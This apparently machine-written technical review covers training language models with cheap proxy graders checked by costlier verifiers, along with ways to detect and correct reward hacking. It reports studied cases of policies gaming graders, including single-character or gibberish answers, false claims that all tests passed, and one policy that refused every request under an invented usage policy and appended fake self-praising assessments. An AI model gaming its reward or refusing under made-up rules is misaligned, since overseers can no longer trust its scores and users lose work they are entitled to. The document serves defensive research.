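| Qwen2.5-7B | TinyV | 51.8% | 54.5% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | TinyV | 57.2% | 60.0% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning model | 55.0% | 57.3% | 25.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned reasoning model | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |

For Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of TinyV's gain came from one benchmark with hard-to-check answers, where accuracy rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. The other three scores changed by between −1.2 and +1.0 points. The training questions were also ones on which the program had already rejected correct answers, so the gain might be smaller on a typical dataset. Huang and colleagues' gain of 2.3 points is better evidence of the typical gain, because they used an ordinary training set and standard benchmarks.

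The fine-tuned grader did worse in training even though it was better at checking a fixed set of answers. Before fine-tuning, the grader recovered 49% of wrongly rejected answers, and 68% of the answers it accepted were correct. Fine-tuning raised these figures to 62% and 73%. But after about 450 training steps, the rewards it gave rose sharply while GPT-4o's grades for the same policy began to fall. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long gibberish, and training eventually collapsed.

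The structure of the cascade makes this possible. A response passes if either grader accepts it. If $\text{FPR}_2$ and $\text{FNR}_2$ are the second grader's error rates on responses that the first one rejected, the cascade's rates are

$$\text{FNR} = \text{FNR}_1 \times \text{FNR}_2, \qquad \text{FPR} = \text{FPR}_1 + (1-\text{FPR}_1)\,\text{FPR}_2.$$

Rechecking rejections can lower the false-negative rate but not the false-positive rate. Even if the program never accepts a wrong answer, the policy can still get one accepted by fooling the second model. Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's own false-positive rate is unreported. Rechecking acceptances has the opposite effect, because an exploit has to fool both graders, while either grader can reject a correct response.

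It also matters whether the second grader reasons before giving its verdict. Huang and colleagues also trained with xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning. Its average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. In a separate test with planted tricks, models that reason before their verdict were much easier to fool. The off-the-shelf reasoning model accepted 23.6% of answers made of empty symbols, although no policy exploited this in training. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies were too weak to find the trick.

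### Sending uncertain comparisons to a strong judge

A learned proxy can be uncertain because two responses are about equally good, in which case a better judge adds little. It can also be uncertain because the responses are unlike anything in its training data, and a better judge could then help a great deal. Xu and colleagues use this second kind of uncertainty to decide which pairs to send to the better judge.

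Their proxy is the pairwise comparer described earlier, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained on 6,766 human preference pairs. It measures how far a new pair is from that data as follows:

1. The model reads the prompt and both responses and produces a vector of internal activations. A constraint on its layers, called spectral normalisation, helps to keep different inputs apart in this space.
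2. A fixed random transformation turns the vector into a list of features, $\phi$.
3. After training, one more pass over the preference pairs produces a matrix $\Sigma$, which is small in the directions that those pairs cover well.
4. The uncertainty of a new pair is $u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^\top \Sigma\,\phi}$, where $\lambda$ is a scaling factor.

In the simplest case, with a single feature equal to 1, $\lambda = 1$ and $n$ evenly balanced training pairs that share the feature, $\Sigma$ is $1/(1+n/4)$. The uncertainty $u$ of a pair is then 1.02 if 100 training pairs share its feature and 1.41 if none do. The proxy also divides its predicted difference by $u$, so its predictions are weaker for unfamiliar pairs.

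If $u$ is above a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 compares the two responses and labels one as better or the pair as tied. The trainer converts this label into a score difference. A tie gives a difference of zero, while a preference treated as 99% certain, for example, gives 4.6 in favour of the better response. Suppose the proxy scores response A above B by 0.6 and above C by 0.9, while DeepSeek-R1 ranks D above A. The advantage of A is its average difference from the others, $(0.6 + 0.9 - 4.6)/3 = -1.03$, so one comparison by DeepSeek-R1 can outweigh several by the proxy.

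Xu and colleagues compared this router with one that sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, a set of 11,943 comparisons, and the time taken to grade them all.

| Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs | Accuracy, random pairs | Time, uncertain pairs | Time, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 s | 518 s |
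| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 s | 1,093 s |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 2,200 s | 1,979 s |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s | 2,615 s |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 s | 5,642 s |

The uncertain pairs took longer to judge, so uncertainty routing took more time for the same number of calls. If we interpolate between the rows to compare at equal time, its lead at the two larger budgets shrinks from 3.1 and 4.8 points to about 2 points each.

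The team then trained the same Llama model with RLOO on about 20,000 prompts, with four responses to each. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 measure how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, and the AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for length. Before training, the model scored 24.5% on Arena-Hard and 22.3% on AlpacaEval.

| Pairs sent to the judge | Arena-Hard, uncertain | Arena-Hard, random | AlpacaEval, uncertain | AlpacaEval, random |
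|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 28.1% | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| 6–7% | 28.9% | 26.5% | 26.3% | 25.7% |
| 9% | 28.9% | 27.7% | 26.3% | 25.1% |
| 18% | 29.8% | 28.5% | 26.5% | 26.0% |

Uncertainty routing scores higher in all six comparisons, but its gains over using no judge are small. At two of the three budgets, random calls to a more accurate judge gave a lower Arena-Hard score than no calls. Either chance moves these scores by a point or more, or mixing the judge's large differences with the proxy's small ones does some harm. On a third benchmark, MT-Bench, random routing at the smallest budget tied for the best score. No run had the judge compare every pair, so we can't tell how much of the possible improvement the router achieved.

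It makes sense to measure distance from the training data, since a policy's responses drift away from that data during training. But distance doesn't reveal mistakes that the proxy learned from the data itself. If confident claims of success often came with good patches in the training pairs, a response that falsely claims success resembles the training data, so the router leaves it to the proxy.

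*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) studies a similar routing problem for models that have already been trained, with several cheap verifiers at different prices and an expensive one to fall back on. If a cheap verifier is confidently wrong about a rare kind of response, the error stays rare in that setting unless users change what they ask, but during training the policy can make it common by producing more of those responses.

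### Buying correct answers for whole prompts

In some tasks, the correct answer to a problem is expensive to obtain, but a program can then use it to grade every response in the group. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, studied which problems to obtain answers for. Their cheap signal was a majority vote instead of a learned proxy, so the most common answer in a group counted as correct. With votes alone, their policies improved at first and then collapsed because training reinforced wrong majority answers.

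They measure the value of an answer by how much it would change the group's advantages. If $A$ is the list of advantages computed with the correct answer and $\tilde A$ the list computed with the vote, the *corrective advantage gap* is

$$\lVert A - \tilde A \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (A_i - \tilde A_i)^2}.$$

Suppose five of eight responses give the answer 12 and three give 15. If 12 is correct, the gap is zero and verification changes nothing. If both are wrong, the correct advantages are all zero and the gap is 2.83. If 15 is correct, every advantage has the wrong sign and the gap is 5.66, the largest possible for a group of eight under GRPO.

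The trainer can't compute the gap without the correct answer, so the team's method, CARE, predicts the gap. A small classifier first estimates whether the majority answer is right, using the policy's internal activations, the spread of answers and the response lengths. For the prompts with the most reliable votes, CARE keeps the majority vote but gives it less weight. A second classifier predicts the gap for the other prompts. CARE obtains correct answers for those with the largest predicted gaps and drops the rest from the update.

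The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3 model. The figures presumably come from the best checkpoints, since most of the runs that relied on votes later collapsed.

| Prompts with a bought answer | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20%, random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20%, chosen by how divided the vote was | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
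| 20%, largest true gap | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| 20%, CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Obtaining verified answers for a randomly chosen fifth of the prompts worked no better than obtaining none. This is substitution again, at the level of prompts, because the model still trained on votes for the other four-fifths. When Wang, Lu and colleagues discarded the prompts without a verified answer, random selection improved, and so did the other selection rules. CARE outperformed selection by the true gap, which used perfect information to choose prompts but kept all the unreliable votes. The treatment of unverified prompts therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of which prompts to verify.

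Dropping a whole prompt changes which problems the policy trains on, but it doesn't favour one response over another. None of these runs weighted the verified responses according to their chance of selection. The doubly robust return does, so the weak result for random selection isn't evidence against it.

### Matching the checks to the expected residual

Verifying only some responses adds variance of $e^2(1/p - 1)$ to the doubly robust return, where $p$ is the probability of verifying a response and $e^2$ is that response's expected squared residual. A trainer that can verify a fraction $b$ of responses should choose the probabilities that minimise the average of $e^2/p$ while keeping the average of $p$ equal to $b$.

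Raising $p$ slightly for one response reduces its noise at a rate of $e^2/p^2$. If that rate is higher for one response than for another, moving some probability to it lowers the total. At the optimum the rate is the same everywhere, so $p$ is proportional to $e$:

$$p = b\,\frac{e}{\bar e},$$

where $\bar e$ is the average of $e$ over all responses. If the formula gives more than 1, the trainer always verifies that response and spreads the remaining budget over the others. The added noise is then $\bar e^2/b$ minus the average of $e^2$, which is never more than under uniform checks and equals it only if $e$ is the same for every response.

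Statisticians use the same rule to decide which people to survey or which records to label. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) estimate an average from a model's predictions and a few true labels, and collect more labels where they expect the predictions to have larger errors. Their estimator is the average of doubly robust returns.

Even a well-calibrated proxy still needs a fair number of checks on its confident scores. If a response with score $g$ passes with probability $g$, then $e = \sqrt{g(1-g)}$, which is 0.5 at a score of 0.5 and 0.1 at a score of 0.99. The confident response should get a fifth as many checks as the uncertain one. Zrnic and Candès use a simpler measure of uncertainty for yes-or-no labels, $2\min(g, 1-g)$, which would give the confident response only a fiftieth as many, and would give no checks to a response with a score of exactly 0 or 1.

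For a proxy with unknown flaws, the trainer has to estimate $e$ from earlier checks. In the arithmetic experiment, Wang grouped responses by the number of operations in the problem and by tenths of the proxy's score, then estimated the typical residual in each group. This can reveal an exploit even when the proxy is confident, because checks on a group full of highly scored wrong answers soon produce large residuals. The training results, given in the previous section, were at best slightly better than with uniform checks.

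In the same paper, Wang also used 64 verifications to pick the best of nine checkpoints from a run, and targeting did not help. When Wang concentrated the verifications on the leading checkpoints, the chosen one was on average 3.2 points below the best, compared with 2.8 points when they were spread evenly.

### Errors that the proxy is confident about

Suppose the proxy's uncertainty is high for 100 of 1,000 responses and low for the other 900. Twenty of those 900 end with the false claim that all tests passed. The proxy gives these twenty responses a score of 1, but the verifier would give them a 0.

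A trainer that verifies the 100 responses the proxy is least certain about finds none of the 20 that contain the exploit. It also misses such responses in later batches as long as the proxy stays confident about them. Each one keeps its reward of 1, so the policy learns to make the claim more often. The trainer can't detect the problem from the verified responses, because none of them contains the exploit.

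Now suppose every response has at least a 5% chance of being checked. With this *random floor*, the verifier checks one of the 20 on average. That response gets a doubly robust return of −19, as in the earlier example, which cancels the other 19 responses' scores of 1.

In 36% of batches, however, the floor selects none of the 20 for verification, and the claim receives its full reward. In others, it selects two or more, and the correction is too large. A 1% floor would also be right on average, but it would select at least one exploiting response in only 18% of batches and would multiply each residual by 100.

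A floor doesn't have to increase the budget. The next table compares ways to allocate 100 checks among the same 1,000 responses. The typical residual is 0.5 for uncertain responses, 0.1 for confident ones and 1 for exploits. The last two columns give the added variance per response for a batch with no exploits and for one with the 20 exploits.

| Rule | Chance of a check, uncertain | Chance of a check, confident | Exploits found | Variance, no exploits | Variance, 20 exploits |
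|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 least certain | 100% | 0% | 0 | Biased | Biased |
| Uniform | 10% | 10% | 2 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| 5% floor, the rest on uncertain responses | 55% | 5% | 1 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Proportional to residuals of 0.5 and 0.1 | 36% | 7% | 1.4 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Same rule, confident residual misjudged as 0.01 | 85% | 1.7% | 0.3 | 0.53 | 1.67 |
| Equal mix of the misjudged rule and uniform | 47% | 5.8% | 1.2 | 0.17 | 0.49 |

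Every rule except the first gives exploits an average reward of zero. But if the trainer overestimates the proxy's confidence and so misjudges the residual, the targeted rule is more than three times as noisy as uniform checks when the batch contains exploits. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) found the same problem in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* when they estimated a presidential candidate's approval from survey data. Their model was trained on few examples and gave poor uncertainty estimates, so targeted sampling produced less precise results than uniform sampling.

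Their remedy is to mix the targeted probabilities $\pi$ with the uniform rate $b$:

$$p = (1-\rho)\,\pi + \rho\,b.$$

They choose $\rho$ to minimise the estimated variance, allowing for some error in the residual estimates. With enough data and reliable estimates, the best mixture is never worse than either rule alone. In the table, an equal mix removes almost all the damage from the misjudged residual and limits the weight on any residual to $1/(\rho b)$, which is 20 here.

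That guarantee applies to estimating one average over a fixed population. A policy in training can start producing a new exploit after the trainer has estimated the residuals, so a developer has reason to keep a larger uniform share than the formula suggests. A very rare exploit will still go undetected for a while. If one response in 1,000 contains it, the trainer will detect it about once every 20 batches with a 5% floor, and more often as it spreads.

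The trainer can add the same floor to the other rules. A cascade could recheck every rejection and a random 5% of acceptances, and a router could send the judge every unfamiliar pair and a random 5% of familiar ones. The trainer has to set each verification probability before it sees the verifier's grade, and draw at random using that probability. It should also keep every probability above zero, record it, and divide the residual by it. Responses that the trainer always verifies have a probability of 1, so their residuals don't change. With this correction, the policy gains nothing on average by writing responses that the proxy is sure about.

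## Checking the run, refreshing the proxy and deciding when to stop

The random checks that correct the reward can also show whether the policy is still improving, which the proxy's score can't do because it usually rises whether the policy is getting better or exploiting the proxy. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical questions and on science questions, each once with a weak rubric grader and once with a strong one. In all four runs, the training reward peaked at the end or within one evaluation of it. But with the weak grader, the medical policy's score on HealthBench peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

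### What to measure during the run

At fixed intervals, the trainer samples new responses from the current policy and has the verifier grade a random selection. Mahmoud and colleagues did this every 25 steps on 300 test prompts, with three frontier models as the reference panel. Ye and Benton collected 100 expert grades every 50 steps in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026). Using the same held-out prompts each time makes the checks easier to compare, because the prompts' difficulty stays the same. If the trainer already verifies a random 5% of training responses, those grades give an estimate for the training prompts without further grading.

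The simplest measure is the gap between the average proxy score and the average verifier score on the same responses. If the gap widens, the policy is gaining proxy score faster than verifier score, but a steady gap may only mean the proxy is badly calibrated.

Error rates on current responses are more informative but less precise. If the verifier grades 100 responses and 22 are wrong, the estimate of the false-positive rate depends on those 22 alone. If the proxy accepts 11 of them, the true rate could plausibly be from about 31% to 69%, so it helps to pool several checks.

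Mahmoud and colleagues examine only what the policy has recently learned, by taking the rubric criteria that the training grader accepts now but did not accept at the previous check. They then compute the share of these that all three panel members reject. With the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions, as mentioned earlier, and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the medical share stayed between 15% and 21%. These figures are probably underestimates, because a criterion counts as wrongly accepted only if the whole panel rejects it.

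The same team tested a signal that needs no grader. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten responses per question, and measured how much less likely the policy would be to write them without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. Within each run, this signal closely tracked the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. However, it requires a rubric and can't detect whether that rubric is incomplete.

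Response length, language and refusal rate take almost no effort to record. In one of Ye and Benton's runs, the expert's score dropped sharply at step 700 because the responses became extremely long and switched language.

### Estimating the true score from a few checks

Prediction-powered inference combines a few hundred verifier grades, whose average is noisy, with thousands of proxy scores, whose average is precise but biased. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for scientific data sets with few measurements and many machine-learning predictions. The method gives valid confidence intervals without any assumption about how the predictions were made, and better predictions give narrower intervals.

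For an average score, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i}_{\text{proxy mean, all responses}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j - g_j)}_{\text{mean residual, verified responses}}.$$

This is the average of the doubly robust return over the whole sample, with $n/N$ as the verification rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is unbiased for language-model judges at any sample size. Its standard error is approximately

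$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_g^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{Y-g}^2}{n}},$$

where $\sigma_g$ and $\sigma_{Y-g}$ are the standard deviations of the proxy scores and the residuals.

Suppose the proxy's mean score is 0.90 on 20,000 responses. The verifier grades a random 400 of them, and the residuals have a mean of −0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.30. The estimate is 0.90 − 0.12 = 0.78. The residuals contribute $0.30/\sqrt{400} = 0.015$ to the standard error. The proxy scores contribute at most about 0.002, because scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.90 can't have a standard deviation above 0.30. The 95% interval is therefore about 0.78 ± 0.03.

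If the verifier's grades are pass or fail and 78% are passes, their standard deviation is 0.41, which widens the interval computed from the 400 grades alone.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 proxy scores alone | 0.90 | ±0.004, around the wrong value |
| 400 verifier grades alone | 0.78 | ±0.041 |
| Both | 0.78 | ±0.030 |

Matching the combined estimate with verifier grades alone would take about 750 grades, so the proxy saves about 350 verifier calls at each check.

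The interval is valid only if the verified responses are a random sample and independent of one another. Xin's study of mathematics checkers found a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group of eight. If the residuals here were equally correlated, verifying 50 whole groups of eight would give as much information as 85 independent responses, and the interval would be ±0.06. Verifying one response from each of 400 prompts is better.

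As with the doubly robust return, the proxy must not be trained on the grades used to correct it, a condition that *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses. When labels are too scarce to set some aside, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) uses the same labels for both training and correction. The method trains several versions of the model, each on part of the labels, and measures each version's errors on the labels left out of its training.

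A bad proxy can widen the interval, just as it can add noise to the reward. The remedy in *PPI++* (2023) is again to multiply the proxy scores by a weight chosen from the data. The resulting interval is essentially never wider than the one from the formula above or from the verifier grades alone. This matters most late in a run that has gone wrong. If the policy has learned to get a proxy score of 1 on every response, the residuals vary exactly as much as the verifier's grades, so the proxy no longer saves any verifier calls.

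#### Targeted checks and repeated checks

Standard prediction-powered inference assumes that the sampling scheme is fixed in advance. As *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes, Zrnic and Candès extended it in 2024 to labels collected adaptively. Their active version is the targeted checking described in the previous section. Suppose half of the 20,000 responses have a typical error of 0.10 and the other half 0.45. Checking the second half 4.5 times as often as the first would narrow the interval by about 15%, compared with checking all responses at the same rate. For monitoring, random checks are often worth using despite the wider interval, since the aim is to catch errors that nobody expected.

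Repeated checks create false alarms. Over 20 independent checks, the chance that at least one 95% interval misses the true score is 64%. *Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides an overall error allowance among the checks. Dividing a 5% allowance equally among 20 checks would widen the interval in the example from ±0.030 to ±0.046. The paper also collects fresh labels whenever the policy's outputs or the verifier change, because an earlier guarantee no longer applies.

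Once the policy is no longer changing, the developer can use an interval that stays valid no matter how many labels they collect before stopping. Wang computed lower bounds of this kind for 220 agents trained on simulated tasks, updating the bounds after each of 2,000 verified episodes. For 218 of the agents, the bound stayed below the true score throughout.

### Stopping, refitting the proxy and continuing

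When the verifier's score stops rising, the trainer can end the run or update the proxy and continue. Ye and Benton tested the second option on two tasks that no program can grade. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for the first experiment of an AI alignment research project. In place of a human expert, a stronger model critiqued each response and scored it out of 100. This model was Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. The proxy was based on the same model as the policy.

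Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 expert grades. This raised the scores the expert gave by 39 points for stories and 18 points for plans. They report other results as a share of that improvement. Training on the unmodified proxy achieved 8% for stories and 39% for plans, even though they used the expert to pick the best checkpoint.

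The basic procedure is a loop:

1. Train the policy on the proxy's scores.
2. Every 50 steps, have the expert grade 100 responses. Continue unless the expert's score has fallen by at least one standard deviation.
3. If it has, stop and collect expert critiques of the current policy's responses.
4. Use the critiques to update the proxy, then resume training.

In one version, the update changed only the proxy's instructions. The expert model wrote rubrics from ten graded examples, and Ye and Benton kept the three that best matched its judgements. For stories, this method achieved up to 35% of the improvement with about 3,000 expert grades, roughly a fiftieth of the number used in direct training. Ye and Benton used most of those grades to choose between rubrics and check for overoptimisation. Updates after the first barely helped. For plans, the method also achieved about 35%, no better than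 the unmodified proxy.

Fine-tuning the proxy to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores worked much better. These proxies were harder to exploit, so Ye and Benton updated them at fixed intervals instead of waiting for the expert's score to fall.

| Task | Expert grades before training | Expert grades per update | Steps between updates | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
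| Stories | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | About 80% |
| Stories | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | About 80% |
| Plans | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 100% |
| Plans | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 100% |

The method matched the full improvement from direct training with a third as many expert grades for stories and a tenth as many for plans. For stories, it reached 80% of that improvement with as little as a twentieth of the grades direct training used.

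A reward head did much worse. Ye and Benton trained one on the expert's scores alone, with as many labels as in the first row of the table. Each update restored its agreement with the expert, but the policy overoptimised it within 200 steps every time. A developer who wants a very fast proxy may therefore need to refit it much more often than these intervals suggest.

The evidence is limited because the "expert" was a language model, there were only two tasks, and each method had one or two runs. The savings also exclude the compute needed to run a proxy that writes a critique of every response.

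#### Why new labels help

Fresh labels cover the responses that the policy produces now, including those that the old proxy overrates. Ye and Benton tested this by restarting training from the original policy with proxies from different rounds. All the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well near the starting policy, but the later ones agreed better after several hundred steps. The new runs achieved the full improvement with the second- and third-round proxies, but not with the first-round proxy, which had been trained only on the starting policy's responses.

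Choosing which responses to label made no difference in the experiments with prompted proxies. Labeling the responses with the most variable proxy scores did not produce a better proxy than labeling a random selection, and neither did labeling those on which the proxy and the expert disagreed most.

Refitting the proxy doesn't repair a policy that has already learned to exploit it. Ye and Benton found overoptimisation difficult to reverse, so the trainer should save checkpoints often and go back to the last good one. If every current response contains the same exploit, new labels give the proxy no comparison with responses that lack it, which is a reason to keep some older responses in the training set. The updated proxy can still have flaws that the policy hasn't yet exploited.

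Better agreement after an update does not guarantee progress either. Ye and Benton measured the correlation between proxy and expert advantages within each prompt, which took about 1,000 expert grades to estimate cleanly. In some later rounds, the correlation was positive but the expert's score still fell. The trainer therefore has to keep checking the verifier's score after every update.

### Choosing a checkpoint

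The last checkpoint is often not the best, and the proxy's ranking of checkpoints can be badly wrong. Wang tested several ways to choose among the nine checkpoints saved in each of the 39 arithmetic runs described earlier. In some of those runs, the policy had learned to copy the classmate's answer. The table gives the average *regret*, which is the accuracy of the best checkpoint minus the accuracy of the chosen one. The number of verifications is the total for all nine checkpoints, divided evenly among them.

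| Verifications | Proxy ranking | Verifier grades alone | Proxy corrected by verifier grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.1288 | 0.0677 | 0.0283 |
| 128 | 0.1288 | 0.0370 | 0.0192 |
| 256 | 0.1288 | 0.0204 | 0.0151 |
| 512 | 0.1288 | 0.0114 | 0.0112 |
| 1,024 | 0.1288 | 0.0070 | 0.0082 |

With 64 verifications, or about seven per checkpoint, the corrected estimate cut the loss from 12.9 percentage points to 2.8. Matching that with the verifier's grades alone took between 128 and 256 verifications. With 1,024, the grades alone did slightly better than the corrected estimate, so the proxy is most useful when verifications are scarce. Wang simulated these choices from saved responses, with a verifier that made no mistakes.

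The highest-scoring checkpoint's estimated score is usually too high. If nine checkpoints are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 0.04, the highest estimate will exceed the true score by about 0.06 on average. After choosing a checkpoint, the developer needs a fresh sample of verifier grades to report its score.

### When the verifier is wrong too

All these estimates target the verifier's average grade. If the test suite passes a broken patch, the corrected score counts that patch as a success, and refitting trains the proxy to accept similar ones. More verification makes the estimate of the average grade more precise but doesn't correct the verifier's errors.

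In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, as the verifier and trained smaller Qwen3 models on its grades as proxies. Proxies that gave a score without reasoning led to ordinary overoptimisation at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. With proxies that had learned from the verifier's written reasoning, the verifier's score rose along with the proxy's, slowly at first and then steeply after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

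Those runs succeeded by every measure described so far. The researchers then read about 100 responses from one of the policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B. The model refused each request, citing a usage policy it had invented to forbid that particular request. It then wrote a marker suggesting that its response had ended, followed by an assessment praising the refusal as correct. Liu and colleagues rewrote the verifier's instructions to target this trick, but the verifier still gave the responses high scores.

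GPT-4.1 did not detect the problem either, although it is a different model from the verifier and compared pairs of responses instead of scoring them one at a time. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, it preferred the 8-billion-parameter policy's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which put the policy above Gemini 2.5, which scored 85.2%. Policies based on two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark, so the outcome also depends on the policy.

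People reading a random sample of responses did detect it. A trick that appears in every response is obvious after reading a few. If it appears in 5% of responses, reading 59 gives a 95% chance of seeing it. Readers should see the original request and the whole response, without either grader's score. For a coding agent, an engineer can review patches that passed and run tests not used in training. These checks are useful because they are unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the verifier.

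Sometimes the rubric is at fault. Even with the strong grader, Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the starting model. Gupta and Joshi put that preference at 78.4% of prompts. The trained policy's responses were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, and the rubrics mostly rewarded including the expected content. Comparing the policy with the starting model without the rubric can therefore reveal what the rubric leaves out. Language models can do this comparison cheaply, but people should repeat part of it in case training has produced responses that mislead such judges.

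A small expert review can miss verifier errors. In their cost comparison, Plesner and colleagues had two experts review 50 rubric verdicts by Claude Opus 4.6. Neither found an error, but that result is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%. Training can also shift the policy towards responses that the verifier misjudges, so experts need to repeat the review on responses from the trained policy.

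Expert grades can correct the verifier's scores in the same way. Suppose experts regrade a random 100 of the 400 verified responses in the earlier example, and their grades differ from the verifier's by −0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.22. The corrected score is 0.78 − 0.05 = 0.73, with an interval of about ±0.05. This treats the experts' grades as correct, so their mistakes remain in the estimate.

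### What to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a list of details that studies of imperfect verifiers should publish. For a run with both a proxy and a verifier, a useful report would contain:

- **The graders.** Give the version, instructions and settings of the proxy and the verifier. Name the grader used for the final evaluation separately, even if it is the same model.
- **The reward.** Give the formula that combines the two scores, the training algorithm, and whether it divides by the group's standard deviation. State how the trainer chose responses to verify and with what probabilities.
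- **All trusted grades.** Count those used to build and refit the proxy, train the policy, monitor the run and choose a checkpoint. Give the total cost and time as well.
- **The proxy's errors.** Report false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training, with intervals.
- **Both scores over time.** Show the verifier's score beside the proxy's at every check, with sample sizes. Mark each proxy update, and state the stopping rule and whether the developer chose it in advance.
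- **The outcome.** Report the final checkpoint as well as the best one, scored on fresh labels, and the variation between repeated runs. Include a run that used the same number of verifier grades without a proxy.
- **Other explanations for the gain.** Test more than one model family, include a run with random rewards, and use a benchmark published after the model's training data was collected.
- **The independent check.** State who read the responses, how they selected them, how many they read, and how often they disagreed with the verifier. Publish some of the highest-scoring responses so that others can judge them.
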